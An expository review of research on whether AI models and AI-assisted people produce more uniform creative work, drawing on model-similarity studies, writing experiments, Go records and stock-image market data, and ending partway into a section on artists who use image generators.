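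The clustering seems to begin before preference training, which researchers often blame for it. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) tested two families of openly available models after each stage of training. The answers were already very similar after instruction tuning, and the later stages made them only slightly more so.

They then instruction-tuned a base model on about 1,000 examples. Thirty of these showed how to write a metaphor, but none was about the five topics they tested, which included time and doubt. The model still favoured one comparison for four of the five topics. Adding a single example of the favoured comparison raised its share to between 48% and 92%, depending on the topic. Adding a single example that compared time to a sandwich had no such effect, and 48% of the metaphors for time were still about rivers. The model began to use the sandwich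 comparison often only after the researchers had repeated the example five to seven times.

Fortier and her colleagues conclude that a model's favourite comparisons already exist in the base model and that instruction tuning brings them out. Their preliminary check found that how often a comparison appears in the training text doesn't by itself predict whether it becomes a favourite, so nobody fully knows where the favourites come from.

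The software that runs a model picks each word at random according to the model's probabilities, and its settings can narrow or widen the choice. The temperature setting, T, raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 100%. Suppose the probabilities after "Time is a" are 60% for "river", 20% for "thief", 10% for "weaver", 5% for "currency" and 1% for each of five odd words. At a temperature of 0.5, "river" rises to 87%. At a temperature of 2, it falls to 34%, while the five odd words together rise from 5% to 22%, and many of them would be nonsense. Another common setting, top-p, keeps only the most likely words whose probabilities together reach a chosen total. With a total of 90%, "currency" and the odd words can never appear.

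Models from different developers may resemble one another because they learn from much the same text, according to Emily Wenger, a computer scientist at Duke University, in *Scientists tested the creativity of AI models* (Dolan, 2026). Jiang and colleagues suggest that some developers may also have trained their models on other models' output, but companies keep most training details secret.

### Do different models give similar answers?

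In *Large language models are homogeneously creative* (2026), Wenger and the psychologist Yoed Kenett gave three creativity tests to 22 models and 102 people. An earlier version, *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025), has detailed figures. One test asks for unusual uses of an object such as a fork. Another gives a starting word and asks for a chain of up to 20 words, each suggested by the one before. The third asks for ten nouns that are as unrelated as possible. For the main comparison, they used seven models, each from a different developer, and measured the distance between the embeddings of different models' answers.

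| Test | Originality of each answer: models / people | Distance between answers: models / people |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual uses | 0.71 / 0.70 | 0.46 / 0.74 |
| Word chain | 0.60 / 0.64 | 0.53 / 0.84 |
| Unrelated nouns | 0.80 / 0.75 | 0.67 / 0.82 |

The models matched people on originality, but their answers were much more alike than people's were. Some of this gap probably comes from wording. When Wenger and Kenett looked only at one-word answers in the unusual-uses test, the gap halved, with distances of 0.71 between models' answers and 0.85 between people's. Comparing a model with a person is also a little unfair, because a model learns from millions of writers and should be closer to their average. Even so, users all receive something close to that average.

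Dolan writes that models from the same company were even more alike. But in the earlier version of the study, five Meta models had an average distance of 0.441, essentially the same as the 0.445 for unrelated models.

Jiang and colleagues collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot, and measured the answers' similarity on a scale where 1 means identical. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as close, at 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same company, asked for a motto for a page about wealth and self-help, both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

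Schaeffer and colleagues object that these similarities lack a proper baseline. Jiang and colleagues compare them with the similarity between answers to unrelated requests, which is about 0.11, but any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, the typical similarity was already 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs passed 0.8, compared with at least 61% of all pairs in the original study. So the models do repeat themselves, but much less than the original comparison implied. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* describes the unrelated answers as only a reference for the scale.

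Jiang and colleagues' best-known example was that AI models' metaphors about time fall into two groups, rivers and weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues found rivers in 90.2% of 2,150 answers from their own data and weaving in only 3.3%, with many other comparisons making up the rest. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

Neither team has human answers to the same requests. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some online, but left them out because they suspected that AI had written most of them. Wenger and Kenett did have human answers, which were about as varied as answers that people gave in person before chatbots were common. Their study is therefore the better evidence that models are more alike than people, though it covers short lists of words, not stories or songs.

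The models may also be getting more alike. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) gave the unusual-uses test and Jiang's 100 requests to 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. They grouped the models by release date and measured the average distance between those from different companies. It fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40 on the unusual-uses test, but only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32 on the 100 requests. They repeated the calculation 1,000 times with different selections of models, and the trend was downward every time.

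This is good evidence that the measured distance declined, but the effect of text length on embeddings could explain some of the decline. Patel and colleagues turned each model's whole list of uses into a single embedding, so newer models might seem more alike simply because they write longer lists. They say future work should control for length. The small change on everyday requests also suggests that the larger fall may be partly specific to the test.

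### Recurring plots and ideas

In a very short story by Franz Kafka, a lost man asks a policeman the way to the station. The policeman tells him to give it up and turns away. Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes in AI*, gave GPT-4 the beginning and had it write 100 endings, none of which resembled Kafka's. The policeman told the man to take the second left in 50 of them and the second right in 18, and 16 endings used a bakery as a landmark.

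To measure this kind of repetition, Xu and colleagues cut stories into short segments. At each point in a story, they had a model write 20 continuations and counted how many contained events like those in the later segments. An event scores −log p, where p is the share of continuations that contain it, so an event in half of them scores about 0.7 and one in a twentieth of them scores about 3. The final score averages these values, with more weight on continuations that start earlier in the story. The scores correlated moderately with how surprising human readers found each segment.

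Xu and colleagues scored 100 stories by people, along with GPT-4 and LLaMA-3 stories from the same starting points, on how distinctive their plots were. The models' stories scored much lower. LLaMA-3's plots also turned up often in GPT-4's continuations. LLaMA-3's scores rose by only 0.6 to 1.6 points when GPT-4 wrote the continuations used for comparison, while people scored more than 6 points higher than LLaMA-3.

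However, the method compares human stories with models' continuations, not with other people's stories. A hundred people might also have given Kafka's traveller similar directions. The study therefore shows that GPT-4 and LLaMA-3 repeat their own plots and each other's and rarely produce what a particular person wrote, but not how often people repeat one another. Both models are also old now.

In *Homogenizing effect of large language models (LLMs) on creative diversity*, Moon, Green and Kushlev analysed 2,200 college admissions essays across three studies. They found that each additional human essay added more new ideas than each additional GPT-4 essay. The difference grew as they included more essays, and it persisted when they changed the prompts and settings.

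A simple example shows why the difference would grow with the number of essays. Suppose each essay contains one idea, and people draw from 1,000 equally common ideas while a model draws from 100. A single essay from either source would seem equally fresh. After 100 essays, people would have produced about 95 different ideas and the model about 63. After 500, people would have produced about 394 and the model about 99. An admissions officer who reads hundreds of essays would therefore notice a sameness that an applicant who reads only one would not.

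### When models work from their own output

Image models also repeat certain subjects. In *ACVA-Bench* (2026), a test of how models draw abstract ideas, GPT-Image-2 repeatedly used rings and hearts in three pictures of marriage, while another model depicted it differently. Three pictures are too few to show much, but the pattern becomes far stronger when one model's output becomes another's input.

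Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025), in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, connected an image generator to a model that describes images. The generator drew a picture from a prompt, the other model described it, and the generator drew a new picture from the description. After 100 rounds, all 700 runs had ended in one of a few familiar scenes, despite diverse starting prompts and seven different temperature settings. The researchers counted 12 main motifs, including stormy lighthouses and palatial interiors, and called the result "visual elevator music". Other pairs of models also converged.

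This is probably because each description leaves out some details of the image, and the generator fills the gaps with something typical. After enough rounds, little of the original prompt is left. *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) also found that loops can settle quickly, with successive images generally more than 0.75 similar from the second round onward. But few people make pictures this way, and anyone who changed the description halfway through would bring in something new.

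Hintze and colleagues never retrained their models, so a user could undo the convergence by starting over with a new prompt. Model collapse, in which models get worse or less varied because they are trained on other models' output, is a more lasting problem. Argus Lab's *AI and creativity* (2024) points out that as people post more AI output online, it will end up in the training data of later models. If a model produces too little of a rare style, the next model is trained on fewer examples of it and may produce even less.

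How much variety is lost depends on how much human work remains in the training data. Suppose 10% of human stories are in some unusual style, and every model produces that style half as often as it appears in its training data. If each new model learns only from the previous one's output, the style's share halves each time and is about 0.01% after ten rounds. If half the training data in each round is new human writing, the style's share of the training data settles at about 6.7%. With only 10% human writing, it settles at about 1.8%. In general, it settles at 2mh/(1 + m), where m is the human share of the data and h is the style's share of human stories.

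Developers can also keep the old human data. If they discard nothing and add one equal batch of model output each round, the style still has a share of about 3.4% after ten rounds, though its share keeps falling slowly. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser and colleagues, 2024), which Jiang and colleagues cite, is more optimistic and argues that accumulating real and synthetic data this way solves the problem. Either way, collapse is most severe when model output replaces human work instead of being added to it. The hard part may be identifying human work, as Schaeffer and colleagues found when they tried to survey people online.

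### How much variety can users bring back?

Wenger and Kenett found that raising the temperature to get more variety soon produces gibberish, according to Dolan. They also told the models to be as novel and bold as possible in a creativity test, and promised $200 for the highest score. The average distance between models in the unusual-uses test rose from 0.46 to 0.58, which closes about 40% of the gap with people. Wenger and Kenett call the improvement slight, which seems too pessimistic. But telling the models to be bland and unoriginal also raised the distance, to 0.49, so part of the gain may come from any departure from the usual instructions.

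Schaeffer and colleagues tried five new wordings of the prompt on their 15 models, from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. The best one told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. With that prompt, the number of independent directions in which the embeddings of all the models' answers spread rose from about 44 to 120. Among answers that the researchers could classify, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 34%. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance, and roughly twice as many answers were impossible to classify. The prompt seems to have increased the variety of wording much more than the variety of ideas. The researchers didn't check whether the metaphors were any good, and if thousands of people used the same prompt, their results could still cluster.

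Asking for several answers at once may uncover more ideas. Of 750 answers giving metaphors about time, 132 listed several metaphors instead of one. These lists were the only source of 26 of the 37 comparisons in the whole set. The effective number of comparisons was 1.9 among answers with a single metaphor and 6.2 across the whole set. A technique called verbalized sampling asks for several answers with an estimated probability for each, so that the user can choose an unlikely one. This could help a great deal, but only if people don't just pick the first answer on the list.

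Another option is to generate many candidates and keep the strangest. Xu and colleagues built a story by choosing the most unusual of 100 candidates at each step. Compared with 20 alternative continuations, the story seemed as unusual as a human one, but compared with 100, it scored 6.4 points below a human story from the same prompt. The method also took about 2,000 times as many calls to the model as writing the story in one go.

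Another remedy is further training, which *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) proposes both for answers that are too alike and for answers that are too scattered. The sandwich experiment suggests that a few unusual examples won't be enough, though repeating them can work.

Skilled users could fairly object that these studies mostly test output they would throw away. The researchers give every model the same short request and keep whatever comes back, while a novelist who uses AI might write a long prompt, reject dozens of drafts and rewrite the one she keeps. Patel and colleagues accept that their study leaves out the user's contribution. Better prompts also help. In Xu's study, prompts that led people to write unusual stories tended to do the same for models.

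Generating many answers and selecting the best can also achieve a lot. *Has the creativity of large-language models peaked?* (Haase, Hanel and Pokutta, 2025) tested 14 models and found that the same model could give anything from a below-average answer to an original one when given the same prompt repeatedly. Only 0.28% of answers reached the level of the top 10% of people. If each try is independent, someone has about a 25% chance of getting at least one answer that good from 100 tries and about a 94% chance from 1,000, though they would still have to recognise it.

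This objection is persuasive for people who take that much trouble. It is much weaker for anyone who uses AI to release as many books or songs as possible, because reading 1,000 drafts would use up most of the time the model saved.

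## Does working with AI make people's creative work more alike?

AI models tend to give similar answers, but people who work with them can ignore or rewrite their suggestions, so the finished work won't necessarily be more alike. Researchers test this by offering AI to some people and not to others, then comparing what the two groups make.

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people in Britain, not selected for writing skill, to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. They randomly assigned each writer to one of three groups and one of three subjects: an adventure at sea, in the jungle or on another planet. One group wrote without AI, another could ask GPT-4 for a single three-sentence story idea, and the third could ask for up to five. Writers could read the ideas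 but couldn't paste them into their stories. About 88% of those with the option asked for at least one idea, and those who could have five asked for 2.55 on average.

Another 600 people then read six stories each, without knowing that some writers had used AI. They rated novelty on a nine-point scale by how novel, original and rare a story was. They rated usefulness by whether a story suited its readers, could grow into a book and might interest a publisher. Access to one AI idea raised novelty by 5.4% and usefulness by 3.7%, and access to five raised them by 8.1% and 9.0%. Readers also found the stories with AI ideas more enjoyable and more likely to have a plot twist, but no funnier.

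These gains are modest. With five ideas, novelty rose by about 0.3 points on a nine-point scale. *Generative artificial intelligence enhances creativity but reduces the diversity of novel content*, the researchers' 2023 draft, reports an average novelty score of 3.85 for unassisted stories, so even the stories with the most help averaged below the middle of the scale.

Weaker writers got most of the benefit. Before writing, everyone took the unrelated-nouns creativity test that Wenger and Kenett also used. For low scorers, access to five AI ideas made their stories 10.7% more novel, and readers rated the stories up to 26.6% better written. This brought them level with high scorers, whose stories readers liked about equally with or without AI.

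Doshi and Hauser used embeddings to measure how similar each story was to the average of the others in its group. On a scale from 0 to 100, stories were 0.87 points closer to that average when writers could get one AI idea and 0.72 points closer when they could get five. These increases are about 11% and 9% of the 8.1-point range of scores among unassisted stories. The assisted stories also moved toward the ideas GPT-4 had suggested, which is probably why they were more alike. Every story had eight sentences, so differences in length probably explain little of the result.

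### Is it a social dilemma?

Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, in which choices that benefit each person leave the group worse off when everyone makes them. A writer who uses AI gets higher ratings, but everyone gets less varied stories. If writers notice the higher ratings, more of them will use AI, and stories will become more alike.

Suppose 100 writers read one another's work. Each writer who uses AI gains 0.3 points but reduces variety, which takes 0.01 points from each of the 100, including that writer. A single user therefore gains 0.29 points overall. If all 100 use AI, each gains 0.3 points and loses 1, so everyone is 0.7 points worse off, yet nobody would gain by being the only one to stop. If the loss were 0.002 points per user instead, everyone would end up 0.1 points better off and there would be no dilemma.

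The experiment can't show which case is more accurate, because nobody rated a whole set of stories. Each reader saw six, two on each subject, which is too few to notice that writers keep having the same idea. Someone who had read 50 AI-assisted sea adventures might rate the next one as much less novel. If so, the reward for using AI would shrink as more people used it, and writers who didn't use it might begin to stand out. This would limit the spiral, as in Martindale's theory that audiences tire of repetition.

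Readers may also penalise writers for using AI. When Doshi and Hauser told readers which writers had received AI ideas, the readers assigned those writers at least 25% less ownership of their stories. Most still thought using AI this way was ethical, so the penalty might not deter many writers.

### How large is the effect across studies?

De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 61 estimates from 19 studies that compared people who used generative AI with people who worked without it. Their conference paper, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports an average effect of d = 0.334, meaning that AI-assisted work was more alike by about a third of a standard deviation. They found that journals' preference for striking results couldn't explain this effect.

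The earlier estimate, from *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), was −0.863. Both estimates indicate less variety, but they have opposite signs because Holzner and colleagues measured how diverse the ideas were, while de Rooij and Biskjaer measured how similar the works were.

The table gives all the estimates as increases in sameness and assumes that scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width.

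| Estimate | Size | Overlap between the two curves | Chance that a random AI-assisted work is more typical than a random unassisted one |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Rooij and Biskjaer, 61 effects | 0.33 | 87% | 59% |
| Holzner and colleagues, 6 effects | 0.86 | 67% | 73% |
| Holzner and colleagues, without one outlier | 0.66 | 74% | 68% |

If AI had no effect, the last column would show 50%. At the newer estimate, about 63% of AI-assisted works would be more typical than the median unassisted one. The two groups overlap so much that nobody could tell from a single story whether AI had made it more typical.

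Holzner's older estimate is larger partly because it rests on four studies with 1,017 people, and removing one outlying result lowers it by about a quarter. One of the four also seems to compare people's stories with stories that models wrote alone, which probably shows a larger difference than a comparison with AI-assisted stories would. The others covered business ideas, research proposals and the stories in Doshi and Hauser's experiment. De Rooij and Biskjaer's figure is the better guide to a typical case because it covers more studies and a wider range of tasks, though there may be no typical case. Almost 94% of the variation among Holzner's estimates reflects real differences between studies, not chance.

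Effect sizes also depend on what researchers count as one observation. Suppose pairs of unassisted ideas have an average similarity of 0.30, with a standard deviation of 0.10, and AI raises the average to 0.35. If researchers count each pair as one observation, the effect is half a standard deviation. If they instead use each idea's average similarity to all the others, much of the variation cancels out. If the standard deviation drops to 0.02, the same change becomes 2.5 standard deviations.

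This may partly explain why the effects in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), which reanalyses four studies of idea generation, range from 0.38 to 5.54 standard deviations. Two distributions 5.54 standard deviations apart would hardly overlap. The direction of the effects is more informative than their size. AI reduced variety in all 32 comparisons, though these aren't 32 independent tests, because they come from only four studies.

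De Rooij and Biskjaer argue that an effect too small to notice in one work may still matter when millions of people use similar tools. Suppose people choose from 1,000 equally common ideas, then AI leads 5% of the people to the same one while the rest choose as before. The effective number of ideas drops from 1,000 to about 859 by Jost's measure, and to about 286 by the measure that gives more weight to common ideas. So a small shift can reduce variety a lot or fairly little, depending on how much one minds seeing the same idea repeatedly.

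### What makes the effect stronger or weaker?

De Rooij and Biskjaer found the strongest effect in tasks with a defined problem, such as finding ways to improve public transport. This is probably because a specific problem has fewer sensible answers, and the model quickly produces the most obvious ones. The effect was weaker in open-ended tests, such as listing unusual uses for a paperclip. They found no clear differences between these tests, writing and visual art.

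Youngblood and colleagues describe an extreme case, a study in which people invented a toy using a brick and a fan. Every idea from people without AI was unique, but 94% of the ideas from people using ChatGPT shared concepts with others. Nine people independently called their toy a "Build-a-Breeze Castle".

Youngblood and colleagues also cite a study in which each person's ideas were about as varied with ChatGPT as with a non-AI tool, but the group's ideas as a whole were less varied. This fits the explanation that people are drawing on one shared source, and it means that users can't easily notice the problem.

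If a single shared suggestion causes the sameness, several suggestions should reduce it. Doshi and Hauser's results weakly support this. Similarity rose by 0.87 points with one idea and 0.72 with five, but a difference that small could easily be chance. Quality improved much more with five ideas, so extra suggestions seem to help writers without making their stories more alike than a single suggestion does.

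Doshi and Hauser also sent GPT-4 the same short request for every writer on a given subject, so writers couldn't mention their own interests or ask for something stranger. The researchers think this limited how much AI could improve the stories. It probably also made the stories more alike than they would be in ordinary use, where people ask for different things.

How much AI improves creative work also depends on skill. *Uneven Gains of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Creativity Enhancement* pools 44 studies of individual creativity and reports a gain of 0.54 standard deviations from AI, with larger gains for non-experts. Holzner and colleagues put the gain at 0.27, and found it among laypeople but not among academics or business professionals. If AI also makes experts' work more alike, that work loses some variety with little gain in creativity.

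### Does the sameness last after people stop using AI?

Two studies tested people after taking the AI away. In *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs*, Kumar, Jordan and colleagues (2024) ran two experiments with 1,100 people in total. In one, people had two minutes to think of unusual uses for each of three objects, such as a tire or a shoe. Some saw seven ideas from GPT-4o, some saw seven strategies for finding their own ideas, and the rest had no help. After playing *Snake* for a minute, everyone tried a new object without help.

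People who had used AI were no more original on the last object and didn't come up with more ideas. In some cases they were less original, and their ideas were more alike. The lasting similarity came mainly from the strategies, which the researchers had included because coaching might teach people to think for themselves. If a model gives everyone the same method, they may keep using it after they have forgotten any particular idea.

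In the other experiment, people looked for a word that links three others. AI improved their scores only while they had it. Afterwards, those it had coached did worse than people who had never had help.

In *When ChatGPT is gone*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) followed 61 university students for 30 days. Half used ChatGPT for creative tasks on five consecutive days, and everyone worked without it on the seventh and thirtieth days. The ChatGPT group's advantage in creativity had largely gone by the seventh day, but its ideas were still more alike on the thirtieth, with an average similarity of 0.39, compared with 0.33 for the other group.

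This is weak evidence of a lasting effect. The gap doubled from 0.03 on the seventh day to 0.06 three weeks later, which shouldn't happen if the effect wears off. The control group's own similarity ranged from 0.30 to 0.48 depending on the day's task, so a difference of 0.06 on a single task is hard to interpret. The many pairs of ideas produced by 61 people also aren't independent of each other, which can make chance differences look significant. One of the paper's tables shows the ChatGPT group still ahead on novelty on the thirtieth day, although the paper concludes that the advantage had disappeared.

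De Rooij and Biskjaer pooled the few studies that tested whether sameness persists and also found signs that it does, but they call the result preliminary. The two papers agree more clearly that the boost in creativity doesn't last.

### When AI made ideas more varied

Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2024), in *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, found the opposite effect on variety. Their 844 volunteers, who came mostly from a newsletter for creative professionals and from Reddit, ranked a set of examples by creativity and then suggested unusual uses for everyday objects. Each person's idea became an example for the next people in the same chain, which ended after 20 people. The 175 chains produced 3,414 ideas. In some chains, all the examples came from earlier people. In the others, a few or many came from ChatGPT, with or without a label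 saying so.

With many AI examples, people's ideas were more varied overall than with none, but no more creative, according to a program that the researchers chose because it agrees closely with human judges. In the chains without AI, ideas became steadily more alike. The distance between them fell by about 0.39 points per person on a 100-point scale, or roughly seven points over a full chain. With many AI examples, the distance stayed level or rose slightly. Having only a few AI examples made little difference.

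The results probably differ mainly because the studies used different comparison groups. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, unassisted writers worked alone, so nothing made their stories more alike. Ashkinaze's unassisted volunteers saw one another's ideas, which began to converge, and ChatGPT's suggestions interrupted this because they came from outside the group.

The volunteers also saw AI's ideas rather than asking a model for help. Ashkinaze and colleagues think that using a model may narrow the range of people's ideas, while seeing its output widens it. They argue that more people see AI output than create it, which would make their result important. However, if AI ideas replaced most of the human ones in circulation, people would again be drawing on a shared source. The experiment's chains were too short to show what would happen then.

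Real writers and designers look at other people's work, so the chains are more realistic in that respect. But the choice of comparison can't explain everything, because the study that found narrowing only in the group's ideas compared ChatGPT with another tool. Youngblood and colleagues also describe story chains in which AI-only networks started out more varied than groups that included people. Mixed groups overtook them in variety because people kept parts of the stories they received, while the models discarded most of what they received. Mixing people and AI seems to help, at least in short experiments.

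### What happened in Go

Records of the board game Go cover a much longer period. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the former world champion Lee Sedol, and players could soon study with programs stronger than any human. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed 5.8 million moves by professional players between 1950 and 2021. They used another superhuman program, KataGo, to compare the chance of winning after each move with the chance after KataGo's preferred move.

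The quality of play barely changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016. To measure novelty, the researchers found the first move in each game that produced a sequence nobody had played before. Such moves tend to come later as the record of past games grows, but after 2016 they began to come earlier.

Novel moves also improved relative to other moves. Before the programs arrived, they scored 0.61 points lower on the quality index, adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, the gap was about 0.09. Players had apparently learned which departures from tradition were sound.

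Go players probably learned general principles from AI programs as well as memorising their moves, because memorising can't explain all of the improvement in their play. About 40% of human moves matched KataGo's choice, but quality also rose among the other 60%. It improved after the twentieth move too, when 99% of games have already reached a sequence nobody has seen before. Players also responded better when an opponent left the program's preferred line.

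Novelty can rise without variety rising, since every player could depart from tradition in the same way. The measure partly accounts for this, because a sequence stops counting as novel once anyone has played it. But the rise in novelty may not have lasted. Youngblood and colleagues cite a study of four centuries of games that found the programs caused only a modest, short-lived disruption. The variety of openings had peaked in the early 1980s and was already declining as many small groups of players gave way to a few large ones.

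Go also differs from the arts in ways that make its result hard to generalise. A player can check whether an unusual move is good by using a program or winning the game, while a novelist has no such test. The strongest Go programs improved by playing against themselves, so they could find moves that people had overlooked, whereas a language model's first suggestion is often the most typical one. Go players also have a direct reason to surprise their opponents, which most people in these writing experiments lacked.

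### Careers and markets

Most of these experiments lasted minutes and paid nobody for being original. A three-sentence idea makes up a large part of an eight-sentence story, and Doshi and Hauser suggest that its influence might fade in a longer one. But a novelist might ask for help with every chapter, and the effect could build up. An experiment that ends after one story can't show which is more likely, or whether people learn to get better results from a model or settle into a style of their own that uses it.

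The experiments also count every work equally, even though publishers reject most manuscripts and readers ignore most of the rest. If people choose the most distinctive works, the books they read could stay varied even as the average manuscript becomes more ordinary. The Hot 100 research on distinctive songs suggests that audiences sometimes choose this way. But selection could also reduce variety if readers like polished, familiar stories and the weaker writers who gain most from AI learn to produce them.

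Some evidence comes from outside the laboratory. *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) reports that de Rooij and Biskjaer also pooled studies of published essays and artworks from before and after AI tools became common. They found a small but significant fall in variety, though again from only a few studies. Hardly any of their evidence concerns music. Studies of artists who take up AI image tools on online platforms can follow the same people over time.

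The largest of the real-world studies looked at college applicants, who have a strong reason to stand out. *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening* (Moon, Kushlev and colleagues) compared personal statements by 372,793 applicants from before and after the arrival of generative AI. The wording became more varied while the ideas became more alike, so counting different words would have suggested that the essays were becoming more diverse.

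## What has AI done to the supply of images, video and games?

The most complete evidence of AI's effect on a real creative market comes from stock images, the ready-made pictures that journalists and businesses license for articles and advertisements.

Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, studied a platform with almost half a billion images and videos. In December 2022, the platform announced that artists could sell AI-generated images if they labelled them, and the policy took effect six months later. For copyright reasons, it still banned AI in pictures of real brands and in news images.

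Goldberg and Lam treated each search keyword, such as "road rage" or "tennis ball", as a small market. Their data cover 1,841 of these markets, with about 3.3 million images by 62,000 artists. AI images couldn't enter the 395 markets where the keyword was a brand, such as Starbucks or Chanel, so these were the control group in a difference-in-differences comparison with the rest. The platform charges the same price for every image, so sellers couldn't respond by cutting prices. The labels identifying AI images are probably reliable, because the platform checks uploads for AI and suspends artists who lie about it.

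After the policy took effect, the number of active sellers per month rose by 88%, or about 940, even though the number of non-AI sellers fell by about 23%. New images rose by 78%, while non-AI images fell by about 800 a month. Total sales rose by 39%, but sales of non-AI images fell.

The 78% and 39% figures seem to be mistakes. The estimates are in logarithms, so a rise of 0.786 means that output grew by a factor of e^0.786, or about 2.19. That is a rise of 119%, the figure the same paper gives later. Goldberg (2026) also gave revised estimates in a talk on the project, *Generative AI & Creative Goods*.

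| Change per month | Headline figure, 2025 | Converted from the 2025 estimates | Revised figure, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New images | +78% | +119% | +136% |
| New non-AI images | about −800 | −20% | −15% |
| Active sellers | +88% | +89% | +47% |
| Active non-AI sellers | −23% | −22% | −29% |
| Total sales | +39% | +48% | +82% |
| Non-AI sales | a fall | −32% | −28% |

Every change goes in the same direction across the versions, and the losses for people who work without AI are similar in size. Estimates of how much the market grew vary much more. The growth in sales is especially uncertain because Goldberg and Lam knew whether an image had ever sold but not when. They assumed that images sell in their first month. When they instead spread sales over time, using the pattern in a smaller sample, the estimated rise in total sales dropped from 48% to about 13%, while non-AI sales still fell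 by about a third.

The flood of cheap images didn't shrink the market, although it could have in Goldberg and Lam's model, where searching takes effort and some buyers give up if most of what they find is poor. However, the chance that a new image sold in the affected markets fell by about five percentage points from about 24%, a drop of roughly a fifth. Since prices are fixed, the average new image earned correspondingly less.

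Goldberg and Lam also measured quality. They trained a program on sales from before AI arrived and used it to predict how likely each new image was to sell. The average score rose by less than half a point, from about 49.4. The score for non-AI images also rose slightly, probably because weaker artists left. A program trained on past sales can only give high scores to images that resemble what used to sell, so it is a poor measure of quality in images that are really new.

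### Did AI make the pictures more varied?

According to Goldberg and Lam's introduction, variety rose by 28% to 35%, depending on the measure, but their main results show an increase of only about 6% (0.005 from a base of about 0.081).

They turned each image into an embedding and averaged the embeddings from before the policy to get the market's typical image. They then calculated how far each new image was from that average, and measured variety as the standard deviation of these distances within a month. New images moved away from the old average, which suggests that AI images were novel for their markets.

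This score doesn't measure how much the new images differ from one another. Suppose a market has 100 different pictures, each at a distance of 0.2 from the typical one. The standard deviation of these distances is 0. If someone adds a picture at a distance of 0.4, it rises to 0.02. If they add 100 identical copies of that picture instead, it rises to 0.10, as if the copies added five times as much variety as the single picture. The platform rejects obvious duplicates, so the real distortion must be smaller, but a large batch of near-identical images could still raise the score.

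There are signs that this happened. When Goldberg and Lam plotted the images in a few markets, the AI images mostly fell in areas that earlier pictures hadn't reached, and were crowded together there. In 2025 Goldberg told Stanford's business school that AI images were "not just copies of one another or of existing images" (Waikar, 2025, *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose*). The 2026 talk instead described them as "heavily concentrated" and warned that this might limit their value.

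AI seems to have introduced some new kinds of picture and then many versions of each. Non-AI images became slightly less varied in the 2025 results. In newer results, artists who don't use AI moved into niches, which might partly make up for the lost variety.

### Why small markets changed most

Goldberg and Lam divided the markets at the median size, 374 images. After the policy, output rose by about 160% in the smaller markets and 85% in the larger ones, probably because AI lowers the cost of the first copy. In their example, an artist earns about $1 each time a buyer uses an image. A photograph that costs $20 to take needs 20 buyers to cover its cost, while an AI image that costs 20 cents needs only one. If only five people a year want a picture of some obscure subject, an artist may well generate one with AI even though nobody would photograph it.

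Part of the difference comes from market size, because ten extra images a month double the output of a market that gets ten but add only 5% to one that gets 200.

Goldberg and Lam estimate that non-AI output fell by about 13% in small markets, compared with 25% in large ones. Non-AI sales also fell less in small markets. AI took a bigger share of the small markets because so many AI images arrived, not because people left them faster. Goldberg and Lam still say that niche markets are particularly at risk and went almost completely to AI. Across all the affected markets, 64% of new images were still made without AI.

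Non-AI output also fell less in markets made up mainly of pictures of people, by about 17% compared with 23% elsewhere. Sellers need a signed release from anyone recognisable in an image, which may be harder to arrange when AI has generated the face.

### What the control group can and cannot rule out

The comparison with brand markets rules out explanations that apply to the whole platform. If the company had improved its search engine, or businesses had started to buy more stock images in general, sales should have risen in both groups. The two groups had also followed similar trends before the policy.

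However, buyers had purchased 82% of new images in brand markets, against 24% in the affected markets, so the same change in advertising budgets might affect the two groups differently. Sellers can also switch markets. If a photographer uploads pictures of Starbucks cafés instead of tennis balls, output rises in one group and falls in the other, which exaggerates the effect of AI. Goldberg and Lam checked for this by giving more weight to brand markets whose images were least like those in the affected markets, and the results were largely the same.

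The control group also can't separate the effect of the platform's policy from that of anything else that affected only ordinary pictures. Several image generators were already public in 2022, and some buyers may have started generating ordinary pictures themselves. Non-AI uploads fell by about 14% in the six months between the announcement and the start of the policy, when few AI images had arrived. Some artists therefore left because of what they expected, or for reasons unrelated to the platform. Those who left may have kept selling their pictures elsewhere, which data from one company can't show.

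The evidence on other stock libraries is mostly industry counts. PetaPixel's *Almost Half of the Images on Adobe Stock Are AI-Generated* (2025) reports Robert Kneschke's finding that sellers had uploaded almost as many AI images to Adobe Stock in three years as other images in twenty. Supply can therefore grow quickly when a library accepts AI images, but the count doesn't measure sales or how many photographers stopped uploading.

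### Artists who take up image generators

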